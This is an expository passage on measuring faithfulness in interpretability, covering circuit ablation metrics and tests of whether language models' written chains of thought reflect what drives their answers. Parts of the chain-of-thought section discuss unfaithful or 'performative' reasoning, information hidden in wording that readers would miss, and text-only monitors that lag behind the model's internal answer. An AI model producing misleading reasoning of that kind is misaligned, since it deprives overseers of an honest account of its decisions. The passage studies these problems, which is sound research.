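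Even the order of averaging and dividing changed the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Wang and colleagues average first and then divide, which gives 2.5/2.5, or 100 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average to 137.5 per cent. On the real data, too, dividing first gave substantially higher scores. The score also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the replacement averages, and it was higher for sentences that mention the repeated name first ("John and Mary") than for those that mention it second.

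Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other circuits, one for completing Python documentation and one for recalling facts about athletes. They argue that noisy measurement is not the whole problem, and illustrate this with a tiny artificial transformer. Its weights come from a written program that outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces those positions with identical ones, so the connection appears unnecessary, but zero ablation destroys them and the model fails.

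Earlier researchers had counted this connection as part of the true circuit, so three search algorithms scored lower for leaving it out. But those algorithms used resample ablation or an approximation to it, under which the connection makes no difference. When Miller and colleagues had all three algorithms ablate connections and compared the results with the circuit that resample ablation requires, all three recovered that circuit perfectly.

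The best circuit for a set of prompts therefore depends on the choice of ablation. For the Mary and John task, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation to those who take that decision for granted. The figure of 87 per cent still measures something definite, but it is not comparable with a percentage from a paper that used another method.

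### Scores above 100 per cent

A percentage score is F(C) / F(M) × 100. If it exceeds 100, the circuit alone favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when the circuit is missing part of the mechanism, because the knockout then removes components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers or the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues describe.

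The formula |F(M) − F(C)| treats scores of 120 per cent and 80 per cent as equally far from a perfect match, but a ranking by percentage puts the circuit with 120 per cent first. A negative score means that the circuit rates the wrong name as more likely than the right one.

The two kinds of error can cancel out in an average. A circuit that scores 50 per cent on half the prompts and 150 per cent on the rest averages 100 per cent without matching the model on any of them. Miller and colleagues found a wide spread of scores in the Mary and John circuit. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. Scores can become that large when the full model barely prefers either name, because the divisor is then close to zero. Miller and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the worst case along with the average.

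### Damaging the circuit and the model together

Faithfulness has a more basic limitation. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical chains of components, C₁ and C₂, either of which can produce the behaviour. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, although it is only half of the mechanism.

Their completeness criterion is meant to catch this. Let K be any subset of the circuit, and let C∖K and M∖K be the circuit and the model with K knocked out. The circuit is complete if

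|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

is small for every K. They call this quantity the incompleteness score. In the imaginary model, setting K = C₁ exposes the omission, because the proposed circuit is now empty and fails, while the model carries on using C₂.

A complete circuit must be both sufficient and necessary, as two choices of K show. If K is empty, the score is |F(C) − F(M)|, the faithfulness gap, so a small score means that the circuit is sufficient. If K is the whole circuit, the score is |F(∅) − F(M∖C)|, which compares a network with everything knocked out to the model without the circuit. Provided the knocked-out network cannot do the task, a small score means that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour, so the circuit is necessary.

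Chang and Bergen reach the same conclusion from a definition of relevance. They call a parameter relevant if changing it affects the behaviour in at least one ablated version of the model, even if it matters only after the main circuit has been removed. A complete circuit contains every relevant parameter, so it is sufficient for the behaviour, and it is also necessary because nothing left after its removal could produce the behaviour. However, a necessary and sufficient circuit may not be complete. Chang and Bergen describe their bigram subnetworks as necessary and sufficient but do not claim that they are complete, because other parameters in the model might also be able to produce bigram predictions.

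Testing every K is impractical because a circuit of n parts has 2ⁿ subsets. Treating each of the 26 heads as one part gives about 67 million subsets, and a computer that tested ten a second would need 78 days. Wang and colleagues instead tried three ways of choosing a sample. They drew subsets at random, removed one functional group at a time, and ran a greedy search that built K one step at a time to make the score as large as possible.

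Random subsets and whole groups gave only small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search, however, found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. (The faithfulness figure is also 87 per cent, but only by coincidence.) Most of these subsets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not say what they had in common. They acknowledge that the circuit fails the completeness test when subsets are chosen by greedy search.

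They also compared the full circuit of 26 heads with a "naive" circuit of 13, which has no backup or negative name movers and fewer of the heads that detect repetition. The naive circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, so faithfulness alone gave no reason to add the other 13 heads. The completeness test did, because when they knocked out random subsets or whole groups of heads, the model kept far more of its performance than the naive circuit did. But under the greedy search, the two circuits did about equally badly.

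### Whether every part is needed

Since the full model is trivially complete, Wang and colleagues also require a circuit to be minimal. For every part v, there must be some subset K of the rest of the circuit for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. In words, removing v must make a difference once K has gone.

This test of necessity allows for redundancy. In the imaginary model, removing one link of C₁ from the combined circuit changes nothing, because C₂ still works. If K = C₂ is removed first, the same link becomes necessary. Backup name movers can qualify in the same way, although they seem barely necessary in the intact model.

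For most heads, Wang and colleagues took K from the head's own functional group, and for some they had to choose it more carefully. Every head then changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of the model's original value, or roughly 0.04. This shows that every head has some effect, but the minimum is small. A more thorough search also makes a circuit look more minimal and less complete, because a single K can be enough to justify a head or to refute completeness.

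### Removing the whole circuit

Many researchers now use "completeness" for something easier to measure. They remove the circuit from the model and check how far the output moves:

D(M∖C, M)

Here D is a distance between the two outputs, and a larger distance counts as better. Chen and colleagues adopt this version and trace it to work from 2022 and 2023. This version covers only one subset from the original criterion, K = C, and measures the necessity of the whole circuit.

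They have a practical reason for preferring the removal score, which is that the original score is very unstable when computed from a handful of random subsets. They ran a circuit search called ACDC five times, and the original score, computed from five subsets each time, averaged 1.1 with a standard deviation of 1.6. Using 30 subsets reduced the standard deviation to 0.6. The removal score, which involves no sampling, had a standard deviation of 0.13.

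However, a stable score for one subset does not show that the score is stable for all the others, and a circuit can score well on a removal test while lacking much of the mechanism. If a behaviour depends on a long series of steps, removing one step stops it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* reports that removing only 20 connections took the faithfulness score below 0.1, although the circuits that could perform the task by themselves were large. Those 20 connections are necessary, but they are far from the whole mechanism.

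### A model with three kinds of gate

A small example by Chen and colleagues shows exactly how faithfulness and removal come apart. Besides AND and OR gates, it uses what they call an ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute independently and add up. There are four inputs, each either on (1) or off (0):

- B₁ = A₁ AND A₂
- B₂ = A₃ OR A₄
- output = B₁ + B₂

With everything on, the output is 1 + 1 = 2. Now consider three candidate circuits:

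| Circuit | Output when run alone | Output of the model without it |
|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 2 | 1 |
| A₁, A₃, A₄ | 1 | 0 |
| A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄ | 2 | 0 |

The set A₁, A₂, A₃ is perfectly faithful, since it contains both inputs to the AND gate and the OR gate needs only one. Removing it leaves A₄, which still turns on B₂, so the output is 1. The set A₁, A₃, A₄, by contrast, gives only 1 when run alone, because A₁ cannot turn on the AND gate without A₂. Removing it leaves A₂, which cannot turn on the AND gate without A₁, so the output drops to 0. This set therefore gets a perfect score for "completeness" in the removal sense, even though it lacks A₂.

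Both sets fail the original criterion. If K is A₃, removing it from the set A₁, A₂, A₃ leaves the circuit with A₁ and A₂, so it gives 1, while the model also has A₄ and gives 2. The set A₁, A₃, A₄ fails even when K is empty, because the circuit gives 1 and the intact model gives 2. Only the set of all four inputs passes for every K.

Chen and colleagues state the general rule as a corollary. The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every input to the AND and ADDER gates and any one input to each OR gate. The smallest circuit with the best possible removal score contains every input to the OR and ADDER gates and any one input to each AND gate. A search that rewards small circuits therefore tends to drop redundant OR inputs when it optimizes faithfulness, and indispensable AND inputs when it optimizes the removal score.

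It is tempting to conclude that a circuit which passes both tests must be complete. That holds in this example, but not in general. Suppose instead that

output = inhibitor AND (mover OR backup)

and that the proposed circuit consists of the inhibitor and the mover. Run alone, it gives 1, as the model does. Removing it leaves the backup without the inhibitor, so the output is 0. The circuit passes both tests, yet it omits the backup. The omission shows up only when K is the mover, because the circuit then gives 0 and the model 1.

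The rule does not cover this case because Chen and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that each gate connects directly to the output. Real circuits often have more layers. In the Mary and John circuit, the S-inhibition heads send signals to both the name movers and their backups. A circuit with the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but no backups could pass both the test of running it alone and the test of removing it, and still be incomplete.

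### When one cause pre-empts another

In an OR gate, both inputs are on and either would be enough. A backup that stays inactive until something fails poses a slightly different problem, which philosophers call pre-emption. For example, a hospital's lights may run on mains power, with a generator that starts only if the mains fail. When the mains are cut, the generator starts and the lights stay on, so a simple necessity test would wrongly indicate that the mains had not been powering them.

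Aaron Mueller raised this problem for the interpretation of neural networks in a 2024 workshop paper, *Missed causes and ambiguous effects*. Chen and colleagues cite it for two dangers of incomplete circuits, pre-emption and non-transitivity. Non-transitivity means that one component can affect a second, and the second can affect the output, without the first affecting the output. A researcher who traces a circuit link by link could therefore include a component that makes no difference to the behaviour.

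Intervening on several components at once would deal with pre-emption. An engineer who disconnects both the mains and the generator will find the lights out, and can then reconnect each in turn to learn that either is enough. But in a network, nobody knows beforehand which components to intervene on together. Each component added to the search doubles the number of combinations, so a circuit of 1,000 connections has about 10³⁰¹ subsets, too many to search exhaustively. Chen and colleagues call this search an NP problem, though they concede that they cannot fully prove it.

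Wang and colleagues dealt with pre-emption by hand. They removed all three name movers, repeated their search for heads that affect the output directly, and added the eight strongest to the circuit. This worked because they had already identified a group of heads that do the same job. The method cannot find backups for a group that nobody thought to remove.

### Combining noising and denoising

Chen and colleagues propose a cheaper remedy. Noising finds the inputs to AND gates and denoising finds the inputs to OR gates, and another of their corollaries adds that either one finds every input to an ADDER gate. Doing both should therefore find all three kinds, and comparing the results should reveal which is which:

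- connections found only by noising belong to AND gates
- connections found only by denoising belong to OR gates
- connections found by both belong to ADDER gates

To build a single circuit, they minimise the sum of two errors. The first is the gap between the circuit and the full model on a clean prompt, with corrupted values outside the circuit. The second is the gap between them on a corrupted prompt, with clean values outside the circuit. The search takes at most about twice as long as before.

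They added this to three existing search methods, which normally use only noising and each handle OR gates differently. ACDC tries removing connections one at a time and makes each harmless removal permanent. At an OR gate with two inputs, it removes whichever input it tries first and keeps the other, which has become essential, so the search order determines which input ends up in the circuit. Edge Pruning learns a mask over all connections at once and also tends to keep one input, depending on the mask's starting values. EAP uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect with all the others intact, so it misses both inputs.

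To test the combined search, the researchers removed circuits of equal size from GPT-2 small and measured the change in its output on the Mary and John task. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For circuits of 1,000 connections, the results were as follows, with higher values better:

| Search method | Noising | Denoising | Both |
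|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| EAP | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Edge Pruning | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.13 |

EAP improved the most, as the theory predicts for a method that misses OR gates entirely. Removing its noising circuit left the model with an accuracy of 39 per cent, while removing the combined circuit left it with 26 per cent. For Edge Pruning, the improvement was smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.1. Denoising alone achieved most of the gains in the table, but its circuits were clearly less faithful. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, and for EAP they were more faithful.

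These figures use the removal score, which cannot establish completeness in the original sense. A comparison that Chen and colleagues made for another purpose gives better evidence. With 30 random subsets K, the combined circuits had an average incompleteness score of 0.3, while the circuits from the three unmodified methods scored between 1.2 and 1.6. Each subset had only two to five parts, and Chen and colleagues did not search for the worst case, whereas Wang and colleagues did so with a greedy search. The difference is still large given the instability of the score, and it is in the direction the theory predicts.

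The combined search also produced more consistent circuits. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits from different random starting points and counted the connections on which each pair differed. At 1,000 connections, Edge Pruning circuits found by noising differed on about 90 more connections than those found by the combined search. For ACDC the difference was about 22, and for EAP about 5. A search that picks one half of an OR gate at random will produce different circuits on repeated runs, and a researcher who runs it only once can't detect this.

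The gate labels seem to reflect real properties of the connections. In one set of measurements, removing either of two connections cut an AND gate's effect on the output from 0.50 to 0.04 or less. An OR gate's effect went from 0.28 to 0.27 after one removal and to zero after both. Removing one connection from an ADDER gate roughly halved its effect from 0.65. In the Mary and John circuit, AND gates mostly joined heads from different functional groups, such as duplicate token heads and previous token heads that both feed an induction head. OR gates almost always joined heads from the same group, as one would expect if those heads are interchangeable.

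The number of gates of each kind in a model is much less certain. ACDC found roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while Edge Pruning found far more ADDER connections in the same model. Correct labels also depend on the two circuits being similar in size. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some ADDER connections appear only in the noising circuit, and the method labels them AND. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits the same number of connections. This is an approximation, because their score for mislabelling was lowest when the noising circuit was 3 to 12 per cent larger. They also acknowledge that other kinds of gate may exist, such as XOR, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Comparing the two circuits cannot identify such a gate.

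## Truncated, replaced and corrupted reasoning

Researchers can remove or damage written reasoning much as they ablate a component, but they don't need access to the model's activations because they only edit the text. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four such tests, which other researchers have since rerun on newer models.

The researchers used a model with 175 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human feedback to act as an assistant, and eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The model wrote 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each, and they then asked it for the most likely answer. In one example, 30 per cent of an imaginary people called the Huhulians own a television, and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The model must calculate what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four.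 It multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 and chooses 7.2 per cent.

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | Score | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | the text after a chosen sentence disappears | prompt and earlier sentences | same answer | necessity of the missing part, sufficiency of prompt plus prefix |
| Adding mistakes | one sentence gains an error, and the model rewrites what follows | prompt and earlier sentences | same answer | necessity, by noising |
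| Filler tokens | dots replace the whole text | prompt | accuracy | necessity of the whole text |
| Paraphrasing | the opening sentences get new wording, and the model rewrites what follows | prompt and meaning of the opening | accuracy | necessity of the exact wording |

All four tests leave the prompt in place, so they can show what the text adds to the prompt but not whether the text would be sufficient on its own.

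### Cutting the reasoning short

In the early answering test, Lanham and colleagues cut each chain of thought after every sentence in turn, starting with an empty chain, and had the model answer from what was left. They counted how often it gave the same answer as it did with the full chain.

Suppose the Huhulian chain stops before the multiplication and the model still chooses 7.2 per cent. Then the multiplication was unnecessary for that answer, and the prompt plus the opening sentence was sufficient. One result supports both conclusions because deleting the end of a text is the same intervention as keeping only its beginning. If the model still chooses 7.2 per cent when the chain is empty, the prompt alone was sufficient.

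To summarise the results, Lanham and colleagues plot agreement with the final answer against the share of the text that remains, and measure the area over the curve. Take an invented set of four-sentence chains:

| Share of text kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as full chain | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

With straight lines between the points, the area under the curve is

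0.25 × (0.60/2 + 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.95 + 1.00/2) = 0.8125

so the area over it is 0.1875, or about 0.19. A score of zero would mean that no cut ever changed an answer. Higher scores mean that the answers depend more on the text, or that they settle later.

The published scores also combine chains of different lengths. Lanham and colleagues calculate an area for each length and weight it by the share of chains of that length. If 60 per cent of the chains had four sentences and an area of 0.19, and the rest had three sentences and an area of 0.10, the score for the task would be 0.6 × 0.19 + 0.4 × 0.10, or about 0.15.

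Very different curves can have the same area. Agreement of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.75 and 1.00 also gives 0.1875, but it stays near 0.80 until the last sentence, whereas in the first example it rises with each sentence. The late jump may only mean that the model copies a conclusion it has just written down, since it almost always states its answer near the end of the chain.

The eight benchmarks gave very different scores:

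| Benchmark | Area, early answering | Area, adding mistakes | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
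| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed more than 60 per cent of the answers on AQuA, but fewer than 10 per cent on each of the three science benchmarks. The scores had little to do with how much the chain improved accuracy. On LogiQA it changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy. So a text can be necessary for a model's particular answers without being necessary for its accuracy. This distinction matters because two of the four tests count unchanged answers and the other two measure accuracy.

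Newer "reasoning models", trained to write long reasoning before they answer, need a signal to stop thinking when their reasoning is cut short. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) describes cutting the reasoning at a set fraction of its steps and then inserting such a signal so that the model answers. It counts separately how many right answers survive the cut and how many wrong ones become right. An agreement score would count a corrected answer as a sign that the missing text mattered, although the model did better without it.

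*Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares forced answers with probes, which predict the final answer from the model's activations. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, both were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while a monitor that read only the text could not identify the answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy started much lower and rose gradually. This difference between question types in reasoning models resembles the one between AQuA and ARC in the 2023 model.

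*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) uses a similar approach to measure how often the predicted answer switches and how much text the model writes after the last switch. The word "decide" in the title may overstate what this shows, because a forced answer shows what the model can work out from the text so far, and the model may not have settled on that answer before it was forced to respond.

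### Inserting a mistake

For the second test, another language model rewrites one sentence of the chain to include an error. The tested model then writes the rest of the reasoning and answers. In the Huhulian example, the altered sentence gives the share of television owners who have at least four as 20 per cent. The tested model calculates 20 per cent of 30 per cent and gets 6 per cent, which is not among the options, then picks 4.67 per cent.

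Replacing a sentence of the reasoning with an error and having the model continue from there is noising applied to text. The error affects the later sentences as a patch affects later layers. If the answer changes, the original sentence was necessary.

On all eight benchmarks, inserting a mistake changed more answers than truncating the chain did. Lanham and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it probably has at least two causes. An inserted mistake gives the model false information, whereas truncation only removes information. Li and Janson draw a similar distinction between spoofing and deletion. The model also writes the rest of the chain by random sampling, so some answers would probably change even if the inserted sentence were correct.

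An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the text, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. The text influenced the computation in the second case, but both cases get the same score.

Whether a model corrects an error can depend on where the error appears. In an example from *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), a model was asked for 1 + 1. It corrected "The answer is 3" when the researchers put those words in the user's message, but not when they put them in the model's own reply. The model could evidently produce the right answer, so when an inserted error changes a model's answer, the model may still have been able to answer correctly without the original sentence.

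A model may also correct an error without showing the correction in its text. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests for this by inserting an arithmetic error such as 3 + 4 = 6, then comparing both the continued reasoning and the final answer with the correct solution. If only the final answer is correct, the model must have corrected the error outside the written reasoning.

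Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, built the possibility of repair into their score. They tested six open reasoning models by inserting a sentence that restated the answer options, either with the letters shifted (A became B, and so on) or with a mistake in the option the model had chosen. They counted a model as faithful in either of two cases:

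- it pointed out the error and kept its original conclusion
- it accepted the error and changed its conclusion accordingly

On average, the six models met this standard in 46 to 58 per cent of cases on GPQA and in 49 to 68 per cent on a set of factual MMLU questions. The phrasing of the inserted sentence strongly affected the scores. QwQ-32B, tested with shifted letters on GPQA, scored 40 per cent when the sentence read as an ordinary next step and 69 per cent when it read as a deliberate revision of earlier work. A low score may therefore mean only that the model missed a sentence that did not stand out.

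Xiong and colleagues also changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning. QwQ-32B gave the altered conclusion as its answer only 20 per cent of the time on GPQA and 13 per cent on MMLU. Reasoning models often write an explanation between the reasoning and the answer, which gives them another chance to undo an edit. When the researchers made the models skip it, the answers generally agreed more often with the altered conclusion. A test that edits the reasoning but lets the model write freely afterwards can therefore underestimate how much the reasoning matters.

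*RFEval* tests 12 open reasoning models on 7,186 problems. Each model has to continue from a flawed argument for a wrong answer, placed at the start of its reasoning. The benchmark includes a case only if the argument opposes the conclusion the model reaches by itself, since otherwise an unchanged answer would reveal nothing. To count as faithful, a model must meet two conditions:

- its reasoning and answer form a consistent line in both runs, with any change of position explained
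- the inserted argument changes the position of either the reasoning or the answer

By this standard, 49.7 per cent of the outputs were unfaithful. In most failures, the model was inconsistent after the insertion, for example by abandoning the flawed argument without identifying the flaw. The models were faithful in 24 per cent of code problems and 28 per cent of mathematics problems, compared with 70 per cent of legal ones. Han, Lee and Do, who built the benchmark, suggest that a model has to fix an error in mathematics or code to reach a solution, and often does so without mentioning it, whereas a legal question can be argued either way.

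This figure is not comparable with those of Xiong and colleagues, because the two definitions treat open repair differently. Xiong and colleagues count a model as faithful if it identifies the flaw and returns to its original conclusion. The formula in *RFEval* counts the same behaviour as a failure, because neither the reasoning nor the answer has changed position from the undisturbed run. A model that is good at catching errors could therefore score well under Xiong and colleagues' definition and badly under *RFEval*'s.

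Both studies found that training affects the results. Adding reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, lowered the *RFEval* score from 60 to 46 per cent in one model family and from 61 to 51 per cent in another. Xiong and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model with a version given further reinforcement learning, and agreement with the altered conclusion on MMLU fell from 82 to 50 per cent. Such training may make models rely less on their written reasoning, or make them better at resisting bad arguments, and these scores do not distinguish between the two.

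### Replacing the text with filler

A transformer does more computation when there are more tokens between the question and the answer. A chain of thought might therefore help even if its content were irrelevant, because the model could use the extra tokens for calculations it never writes down. To test this, Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain with a string of dots, varying its length from zero to that of the longest chain the model had written for that question.

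The test separates two possible sources of the benefit:

- effect of content = accuracy with the chain − accuracy with filler of the same length
- effect of length = accuracy with the filler − accuracy with no chain

Adding extra tokens in the form of dots did not raise accuracy on any of the eight benchmarks, and it lowered accuracy slightly on some. On AQuA, the chain of thought raised accuracy from 28 to 43 per cent, so its content must account for the whole 15-point gain. The written text was necessary for this improvement, and extra tokens alone were not sufficient.

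Some recent models do benefit from filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes experiments by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 tokens of counting raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18 to 34 per cent on questions that require three facts in succession. Nobody had trained the model to use filler. In the paper's own experiments, the gains grow with the amount of filler, then level off and decline.

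Yet *Think Fast* (2026), which tests frontier models without written reasoning, found that filler had practically no effect when it pooled all its benchmarks. Filler also had no significant effect on the vast majority of individual benchmarks, and it lowered performance on one. Repeating the question once helped GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus models a little, but further copies added nothing. The two findings on filler are compatible if it helps mainly with questions that need several steps of recall. The 2023 result therefore still holds for many tasks, but it is no longer safe to assume that it holds for a new one.

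Even where filler helps, it shows only that a model can do useful computation without writing it down. The same model might rely on the content of an ordinary chain of thought. In the Gemini example, the model still got two-thirds of the questions wrong when given filler.

Later researchers have used the name "filler tokens" for somewhat different tests. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replace the whole chain with a single "..." and count the chain as faithful if the answer changes. This removes the chain's length along with its content, so it tests necessity, much like truncation to zero. It cannot show whether extra tokens help. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) replaces a growing share of the chain with "lorem ipsum" dummy text and also checks whether the answer changes.

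### Changing only the wording

A chain of reasoning could influence the answer through something other than its apparent meaning. Its word choice or punctuation might carry information that the model can use but a human reader would miss. Truncating the chain or inserting errors would then change the answer, so the chain could pass both tests and still mislead its readers.

Lanham and colleagues had a language model reword the first sentence of each chain, then the first two, and so on. They left the question out of its prompt so that it would not substitute a better argument. The tested model then completed the chain and answered. They did not reword whole chains, because the last sentence usually states the answer and any good paraphrase would preserve it.

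Accuracy barely changed on almost all the benchmarks. In this test, unlike the other three, an unchanged result counts in favour of the written reasoning, because it indicates that the exact wording was unnecessary and the meaning was sufficient to preserve performance. However, the tested model wrote the end of the chain itself, so it could have put hidden information back into the later sentences. Equal accuracy also does not guarantee that the model gave the same answer to each question.

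The audio study reran all four tests on two models, AF3 and Qwen2.5-Omni. Rewording barely changed their answers, but truncation, errors and filler text changed many of them. One would expect this pattern if the models used the meaning of the text.

The paraphrasing score also behaves differently from the other three when researchers train a model to do well on one of the tests. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen examples, raised the scores for early answering, mistakes and filler by 0.05 to 0.09, whichever of the four tests it targeted. But targeting any of those three lowered the paraphrasing score, by up to 0.06. This may be because a model that depends more on its written reasoning becomes more sensitive to any change in it,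 including rewording. With another training method, the paraphrasing score fell in only one of the three cases.

### When the model could have answered anyway

The main objection to these tests is that written reasoning can be accurate even if deleting it leaves the answer unchanged. Suppose a model can add 12 and 15 without writing anything, but writes "10 + 10 = 20, 2 + 5 = 7, so 27" when asked for its reasoning. If the network carries out the same steps internally, the text describes them accurately, yet the model gets the same answer without it. The prompt and the text can each produce the answer, as in the parallel wiring described earlier, so a necessity test misses the text for the same reason that ablation misses a redundant head.

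Lanham and colleagues call reasoning "post-hoc" if the model produces it after the answer has become inevitable, and they acknowledge that such reasoning can still be faithful. They argue only that there are fewer ways for reasoning to be unfaithful if the answer depends on it. Under this interpretation, if the answer changes when the reasoning is altered, that is evidence of dependence, but an unchanged answer leaves open whether the reasoning is faithful.

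The distinction matters most when researchers compare models. In a further experiment, Lanham and colleagues measured only how often a model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, unchanged answers became more common as models got larger and as the problems got easier. They concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks, and that a less capable model may be preferable when faithful explanations matter.

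Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, dispute this. They repeated the experiment with three families of open models and found a similar trend under some conditions. However, weak models often gave the same answer twice simply because they favoured a particular letter. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divided one rate by another:

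normalised score = U / N

U is the share of questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain of thought. N is the share on which the model picks the same letter without a chain after the researchers shuffle the options. The normalised score correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect fit), but U alone did not (R² = 0.025). Bentham and colleagues concluded that the score may be a poor measure of faithfulness, because models that are good at the task would be rated unfaithful.

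Part of that correlation is built into the formula, as two invented models with four options per question show:

| Model | U | N | U / N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Always right, with or without a chain | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4 |

The accurate model still picks the correct option after the options are shuffled, and that option keeps its letter in only a quarter of random shuffles. N therefore tends to fall as accuracy rises, which raises the normalised score even when U is constant. This makes the figure of 0.74 weaker evidence, but it doesn't weaken the objection itself. Both models in the table have a U of 1, and we can't tell from either result whether their written reasoning is true.

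*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also supports separating the two questions. It found that unchanged answers occur mostly on questions where the model has a strong prior belief, while unfaithful reasoning is more likely where its belief is weak. If so, researchers who treat unchanged answers as a sign of unfaithfulness will tend to focus on questions where unfaithful reasoning is less likely.

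In *RFEval*, faithfulness and accuracy were almost unrelated after controls for model and task (r = 0.09). This suggests that a test can avoid the confound, but *RFEval* does not measure the difference between answers with and without a chain, so its result does not remove the confound from that comparison. *Reasoning Theater* offers a different reply, calling the reasoning on easy questions "performative" because the answer is available inside the model long before it appears in the text. This mismatch in timing is real, but it does not by itself make the steps false, since an ordinary proof also leaves its conclusion to the end even when its author has known it all along.

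*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reran the four tests in different languages and reports that measured faithfulness is higher in languages with fewer resources. Models are usually weaker in these languages, so the objection would predict that they depend more on the text. The study controls for the length of the chain and the model's confidence in its answer. Some of its early-answering estimates change sign when it leaves out the Aya and Llama model families, so the pattern may depend on the models chosen.

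### Unlearning a step

Bentham and colleagues suspected that capable models store the information from a chain's steps in their weights, and suggested editing the weights to find out. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) developed a similar test in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. They argue that deleting a sentence from the text leaves the knowledge behind it in the model, which may reconstruct what is missing.

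The test, called FUR, has four steps:

1. The model writes a chain of thought, and the researchers split it into sentences.
2. They train a copy of the model to make one of these sentences less probable, changing only part of the feed-forward layers.
3. They ask the altered copy for an answer without any written reasoning.
4. They repeat this for every sentence, each time starting from the original model.

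If the answer changes for at least one sentence, the chain counts as faithful. The training targets only content words such as nouns, verbs and numbers, because earlier attempts damaged the model's ability to write out reasoning.

Such training could easily damage the model in other ways, so Tutek and colleagues added checks. The probability of the targeted sentence fell by an average of 19 to 72 per cent, depending on the model and benchmark. At least 95 per cent of answers to other questions from the same benchmark stayed the same, and accuracy on MMLU fell by no more than 0.3 percentage points. General damage is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of the changed answers.

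The unlearning experiments used four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, and included only questions that a model answered the same way with and without a chain. For these questions, truncating the chain to zero would suggest that the text was unnecessary. But unlearning a step changed the answer in 22 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. This is the best evidence for the objection about easy questions, because many chains that the models did not need contained information that the models were using.

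FUR classified more chains as faithful than an inserted-error test did in 12 of the 16 comparisons. For Llama-3-8B on OpenBookQA, 44 per cent of chains passed FUR and 18 per cent passed the error test. But for Phi-3 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the rates were 22 per cent for FUR and 50 per cent for the error test, so passing either test does not guarantee passing the other. Longer chains also favour FUR in this comparison, because one influential sentence is enough for the whole chain to pass.

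Tutek and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound. If the answer stays the same, the unlearning may have failed, the model may have had another route to the answer (redundancy again, but within the weights), or the chain may have been unfaithful. Stronger unlearning went with more changed answers (a correlation of 0.94), which they took as a sign that the chains were generally faithful. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because stronger training could change more answers for other reasons.

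The four tests of Lanham and colleagues remove text to check whether the model uses what it has written, which Tutek and colleagues call contextual faithfulness. FUR tests what they call parametric faithfulness. It removes knowledge from the model's weights, and the model never sees the chain when it answers. A chain can therefore pass FUR even if the model would have ignored every word of it.

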